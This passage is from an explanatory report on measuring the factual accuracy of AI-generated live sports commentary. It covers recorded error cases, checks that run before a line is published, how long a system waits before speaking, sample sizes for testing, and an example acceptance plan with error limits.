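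But Embark had launched live AI commentary inside the game a month earlier. The commentary names players and describes what they have just done, so it could credit the wrong person or announce something that never happened. An evaluator could measure these errors by comparing each call with the game's log.

One small website has published the kind of error list that is missing for larger products. Its simulated basketball games have spoken commentary made from a library of recorded names and phrases, not from a video-language model. In basketball.casa's *New voices for the commentary, hosts who say only what happened* (2026), the site lists four kinds of mistake:

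- a name that belonged to nobody in the league
- a basket on a play when nobody had scored
- a block when the play was really a foul
- the same player on both sides of one play

The site now checks each phrase against the play before using it, and found none of these mistakes when it reviewed games after the change. It doesn't say how many games it reviewed or give the error rate before the change. Simulated games are also an unusually easy setting, because the simulation can record exactly what happened.

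The same site tested how clear the voices were by transcribing them with speech recognition software, which misheard about a quarter of the words in joined lines with the old voice and about a tenth with the new one. An evaluator who works only from an automatic transcript of spoken commentary could therefore blame the narrator for the software's mistakes. It is safer to check the system's own text, then test separately whether listeners hear the names and results correctly.

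Human commentators also make serious mistakes on air. In June 2026, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT removed a veteran commentator from its World Cup team for mixing up Iran and New Zealand, according to WDBO's *Turkish state broadcaster drops veteran World Cup commentator over Iran-New Zealand mix-up* (2026). A single failure by an AI commentator wouldn't show that it is less accurate than a person.

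The shortage of cases may partly reflect how hard spoken errors are to prove. A listener who hears a false call needs a recording of it, while anyone can take a screenshot of a false headline.

### Why the cases give no error rate

News reports cover only the errors that someone noticed and publicised, so they do not give the total number of errors a system made. They also do not give the number of claims it produced, which companies rarely publish. When the BBC covered the Littler alert, Apple had not disclosed how many reports of faulty summaries it had received.

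The number of news stories about a system depends on at least three things besides its error rate:

- News stories = outputs × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors publicised

If one system sends a million alerts, of which 0.1% are wrong, and another sends 10,000, of which 5% are wrong, the first makes 1,000 errors and the second 500. If one in 100 of each system's errors becomes a news story, the first system will have ten stories and the second five. The first will look twice as bad, although its error rate is 50 times lower.

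People are also more likely to notice some kinds of error than others. They can tell without a reference that a report is wrong if it says an officer turned into a frog or an ice hockey game had a fourth period. The false two-goal deficit was much more believable and might have gone unnoticed without the other error beside it. Few people will notice if a system attributes an ordinary foul to the wrong player. Incident reports are therefore particularly poor evidence about plausible errors.

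Errors about famous people are also more likely to be noticed. Fans knew Raducanu's ranking, and millions of people knew who Morgan was. A wrong win count for an obscure player, or a recap that left out a reserve goalkeeper's last match, would probably attract no attention. Errors by home cameras are mostly private, and only someone who knows what happened in the house can recognise them.

A lack of reported errors is weak evidence of accuracy. In 2025, Major League Soccer published AI-generated recaps with a notice that its editorial staff had not reviewed them. Fans and journalists objected, but Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025) cites no factual mistakes. The recaps may have been accurate, or critics may have had no reason to check every detail because they objected to the whole idea.

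Most reported cases also don't include the data the system received. The Raducanu profile was false, but only that data could show whether it was unfaithful to its input. Publishers correct or delete the text once people complain, so the evidence can disappear. Anyone who reports a case should save the output, its timestamp and, if possible, the input.

A documented case is still useful as a starting point for a test. An evaluator can recreate the conditions and vary them, for example by having the system summarise 200 stories about semi-finals and counting how many summaries announce a champion. This gives an error rate for that situation. To estimate the rate in normal use, the evaluator has to check a random sample of the system's full output, including items nobody complained about.

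## Deciding whether a live system is good enough

A live system's faithfulness depends most on whether it writes from a structured data feed or has to work out what happened from pictures. That choice usually comes before any testing.

### Data feeds and pictures

A feed gives the system an event that someone has already identified, such as a goal with its scorer and minute, and the system only has to put it into words. A system that works from pictures must also detect the event, identify the players and determine when the event is complete.

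Feed-based systems can score very highly. *Natural Language Generation for Automated Sports Broadcasting*, Omento's master's thesis from Turin, describes one in which a user picks an event and types in a few details, and GPT-3.5 writes the commentary, with player statistics from a database. Omento generated 200 comments about invented matches, 20 for each of ten kinds of event. A manual review found that 198 matched the input, an event-level accuracy of 99%.

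The review was probably lenient. The thesis prints ten of the better comments, and Omento points out unsupported details in two of them: a remark that Paris Saint-Germain "were just getting into their rhythm" and a crowd of 70,460. In another comment, a Barcelona attack ends because Kylian Mbappé is offside, but he plays for Real Madrid. Even if the first two comments are the errors that the review counted, the Barcelona comment is a third.

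A written ticker can also be generated from radio commentary, which adds the risk of transcription errors. *A Novel Approach to Automated Live-Ticker Generation in Football* (Anurathan, Rössle and Klaiber) used Whisper and GPT-4 to turn a four-minute German radio report on Stuttgart's win over Wolfsburg into a ticker. The system tracked the score correctly but credited the opening goal to the wrong Stuttgart player, although the transcript had the right one. It also added match minutes that weren't in the transcript. The English translation called a late Wolfsburg goal an "equalizer", although it only reduced the deficit. The paper measured only how similar the ticker was to the transcript, so its scores don't show what share of the events was right.

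Omento's 99% isn't comparable with the 48.8% precision that Jia and colleagues measured for SoccerNarrate. Omento's system received every event it had to describe, so the test couldn't detect missed events or bad timing. The test also treated the typed details as correct, so a user's mistake would not have counted as an error. SoccerNarrate had to find the events in video itself, and its scoring method gave even human commentators only 48.0%.

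A fair comparison would run both kinds of system on the same live matches and check them against a reference that neither had received. It would include the data operator's mistakes and the time it takes to enter each event. The feed-based system would probably still report fewer false events, just as the models that Zheng and colleagues tested did better with exact board positions than with video.

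Where a reliable feed exists, a sensible design takes names, scores and event types from it and uses the pictures only for details the feed lacks. If the two disagree, the system can wait or leave the claim out.

### Checks before release

A publisher can also check each line before the audience receives it. Most public evidence about these checks comes from accounts by developers, who have an interest in making their products look reliable and rarely publish error rates.

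A simple check allows only names and numbers that belong to the play. basketball.casa, a small site with simulated games, drops any line that fails this check instead of repairing it, according to its *Every game now has a two-voice commentary* (2026). The site announced the rule on 12 November, but mistakes still got through, and on 30 November it announced stricter checks. For example, the hosts can now mention a free throw only when one is happening. Because a check may not work as its developer describes, an evaluator should test it with planted errors.

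The PGA Tour uses a similar check on a much larger scale. *PGA TOUR calls every shot in real time*, an account by AWS, the tour's technology supplier, describes commentary on more than 30,000 shots per tournament. A separate language model extracts the player's name, the distance and other shot data from each comment, and the system publishes the comment only if these details match the source data.

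An earlier account, Provan and Pezzetti's *PGA TOUR® enhances AI commentary by operationalizing generative AI*, describes a looser rule, under which the system rejected a comment if the judge raised three or more flags. A comment with the wrong player and the wrong distance might get only two flags and pass. AWS's *PGA TOUR automates play-by-play commentary with Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a combined score with a minimum for publication, which could also let one serious error through if everything else was right. It is safer to block a line for any wrong name, score or result.

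The check also has to compare who did what, and for which team. Omento's comment about Mbappé would pass a check for the right names alone, because both Mbappé and Barcelona were presumably in the match.

ZenML's *Automated Sports Commentary Generation using LLMs* (2023) summarises a talk by WSC Sports, a company that makes narrated highlights. Its system compares each statement with the play data and can catch a script that calls a two-point basket a "steal". Some of the other mistakes described in the talk are harder to catch because the names and numbers could all be correct. One script described a team as "still leading" less than a minute into the game, and a model might call a player a rookie two years too late.

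Human reviewers can catch errors of this kind in a limited number of lines, but they could not review 30,000 golf comments as they appear. For messages shown in the ballpark at baseball's All-Star Game, Google describes a team that would choose an AI-written option, edit it and approve it. At the Ryder Cup, analysts can select which AI insights to publish.

Other developers disclose less. DP World Tour's *Virtual Eye Sustainable Broadcast Technology Case Study* describes a system that queues content "without human intervention" and used the PGA TOUR's commentary model at the Genesis Scottish Open, but it gives no accuracy figure. In a 2026 interview, Computer Weekly's *Michael Cole, chief technology officer, DP World Tour*, Cole described the tour as "still quite reliant upon people" for its digital narrative. Sports AI Radar's *Leagues and events are turning their apps into an AI second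 commentator* (2026) reports that by November the tour was publishing AI commentary on every player's shots. IBM (2025) announced an assistant that answers questions during Wimbledon matches. The announcement mentions training on the tournament's editorial style but no checks on the answers.

Dropping lines reduces recall. At first, basketball.casa discarded the later of two lines that came close together, and most plays got no line. Letting the later line wait a few seconds and covering more kinds of play raised the total in one game from about 170 lines to 370. Publishers should record what share of lines their checks remove and have people read a sample of them, because a check that mostly rejects true lines makes the narration less complete without making it much more faithful.

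### What a delay buys

Some sports allow more time for checks than others. AWS reports a delay of less than ten seconds for golf, where a player's next shot is usually minutes away. Baseball fans following an app expect updates almost immediately. Graser and Frost (2026) explain in *Calling the game*, Major League Baseball's own account of its system, that generating insights live took too long. The system now writes them slightly ahead, using the day's line-ups, and takes about two seconds to choose one that fits the situation.

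Writing in advance leaves time to check background facts, although Graser and Frost don't describe such a check. An advance check can't establish what happens on the next pitch, and a prepared fact can go out of date. One of their examples, that Myles Straw has never been on the injured list, could become false at any time. The system should therefore recheck prepared or delayed lines just before publishing them.

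A system that narrates from video gets more evidence by waiting. A second after a shot, the pictures usually show whether the ball went in. A few seconds later, they may show the assistant referee's flag. A video review can take minutes, which is longer than a short delay can cover, so the narrator has to present the goal as provisional. A broadcaster can delay the pictures and commentary together to keep them synchronized, but people with a faster source will learn the result first.

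An evaluator can find a suitable delay by running the system on the same matches with delays of 0, 2, 5 and 10 seconds and counting the false goals at each setting. If five seconds removes most of them and ten removes hardly any more, the extra wait isn't worth it.

The decision to speak also depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of making a false claim, and *M* the cost of holding back a true one. Speaking has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which gives:

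- Speak if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If announcing a false goal is 19 times as bad as reporting a real one a few seconds late, the system should announce a goal only when its estimated probability that one was scored is above 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for a throw-in, the threshold is 50%. The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, so the evaluator should check that about 95 of every 100 claims rated at 95% are true.

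Silence is usually better than a hedge when the event is unclear and unimportant, such as a possible touch in midfield, but a hedge is better when the audience already knows something has happened. For example, a narrator can say "The ball's in the net, but we're waiting for the flag" to describe what the pictures show without announcing a valid goal. For a home camera, "an animal is in the family room" is safer than guessing the species.

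A system that hedged everything would make few errors but tell people little. The evaluator should count hedged claims separately and give no credit for a claim such as "that might be a goal" unless the system later reports the outcome.

### How much testing is enough

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If a share *e* of all claims contains a serious error and the claims are independent, the probability of finding none in *n* claims is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *e* that makes this probability 5%:

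- Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If 300 claims contain no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. At that rate, a golf tournament with 30,000 comments would have 300 wrong ones. Omento's test found two errors in 200 comments, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 3.1%, even if the review missed nothing.

For rare and serious errors, a rate per match is easier to interpret. If false goals occur independently at an average rate of *r* per match, the probability of none in *m* matches is e^(−*rm*), where e is about 2.718. To support a claim of fewer than one false goal in ten matches, this probability must be at most 5% when *r* is 0.1, which takes about 30 matches. Each error found increases the number:

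| Serious errors found | Matches needed to support fewer than one in ten matches | Independent claims needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 48 | 475 |
| 2 | 63 | 630 |
| 3 | 78 | 775 |

These numbers assume the evaluator finds every error. If it catches only 80% of false goals, the test needs about 38 matches with no detected false goals.

Good systems can fail such a test by chance. One that averages a false goal every 20 matches meets the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of reporting none in 30 matches. A system that averages one every 100 matches has a 74% chance. A good system is less likely to fail a longer test that allows a few errors. The evaluator should fix the number of matches and the permitted errors in advance, because adding matches until the system passes makes a false pass more likely.

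### Why claims from one match are not independent

Claims from one match share the same players, shirts, lighting and camera positions. A model that confuses two defenders may do so throughout the match, and a streaming model may repeat a wrong score it has already given. Three hundred claims from ten matches therefore contain less information than 300 claims from 300 matches.

If each match supplies *k* claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same match, the effective number of claims is:

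- Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*]

Suppose 300 claims come from ten matches, with 30 claims each and a correlation of 0.1 within each match. The effective sample size is 300/3.9, or about 77. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4% instead of 1%.

When a test does find errors, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole matches:

1. From the tested matches, draw the same number at random. Some matches will appear more than once and others not at all.
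2. Keep every claim from each match drawn, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 20 matches have 50 claims each. One match has 21 errors, and each of the others has one, so the overall error rate is 4%. Treating all 1,000 claims as independent gives a range of about 3% to 5%. Resampling by match gives 2% to 8%, because some draws leave out the bad match and others include it three times.

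To compare two systems, the evaluator should use the same resampled matches for both, so that an unusually hard match affects both scores. For camera alerts, the evaluator should resample homes, and for meeting summaries, meetings, or teams if the same people meet every week.

Resampling doesn't work when a test finds no errors, since every draw then has an error rate of zero. In that case the evaluator should use the bound based on the number of matches. Resampling is also unreliable with only a few matches.

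### An acceptance plan

A publisher should set separate limits for serious and minor errors, because a low average can hide a false goal. The limits in this table are examples for soccer commentary:

| Measure | Example limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| False goals, penalties and red cards | Fewer than one in ten matches | People check every such claim |
| Other false claims | Below 5% of claims | People check a random sample from each match |
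| Recall of goals, penalties and red cards | At least 95% | Compare with the official log |
| Recall of other events on an agreed list | At least 60% | Compare with a reference made from the video |
| Late reports of goals | At most 5% come more than ten seconds late | Compare the times of the words and the events |

The worse end of each 95% range should meet the limit, not just the average. Suppose the test matches contain 80 goals, penalties and red cards in total. If these are independent and the system reports all of them, the lower bound on recall is about 96%. If it misses one, the bound falls to about 94% and the system fails. The recall limits also prevent a system that says nothing from passing.

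Limits should be stricter where the audience has no other evidence of what happened. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors could be especially misleading in text-only live updates, because readers depend on the text. People watching the match might notice an error, such as a shot described as on target when it went wide.

The test set should include matches from a new season, with stadiums and teams that the developers didn't use for tuning. New players, different kits and lower camera positions can cause errors that earlier matches didn't reveal. The evaluator should report results for each of these groups separately, since 30 matches without errors in one league are weak evidence of accuracy in another. Recent matches are also useful because a language model may have learned the results of older ones during training.

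The publisher should test the system again after any change to the model, its instructions or the feed format. Provan and Pezzetti describe rerunning past tournaments and setting a pass mark, since a system rarely passes a full set of evaluations. A pass mark is reasonable for style and minor details, but the publisher should keep every past case of a serious error and require the new version to handle all of them correctly. The publisher can then run the new version privately alongside the old one during live matches and have people check the claims that differ. After a major change, the publisher should restart the count of clean matches.

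Once the system is in use, people should keep checking random samples as well as complaints. Provan and Pezzetti describe a dashboard that lists published and rejected comments, with the expected and extracted values for the rejected ones. A correction log should also record:

- the exact words and when the audience received them
- the input and the version of the system
- whether the error came from the feed, the model, a check or an editor
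- who noticed it, and how long the correction took

The publisher also needs a rule for switching the system off. If the limit is one false goal in ten matches, a system exactly at that limit would report four or more in ten matches only about 2% of the time. Four would be strong evidence that the system now exceeds the limit, and a cautious publisher would go back to fixed text from the official feed well before the count reached four.
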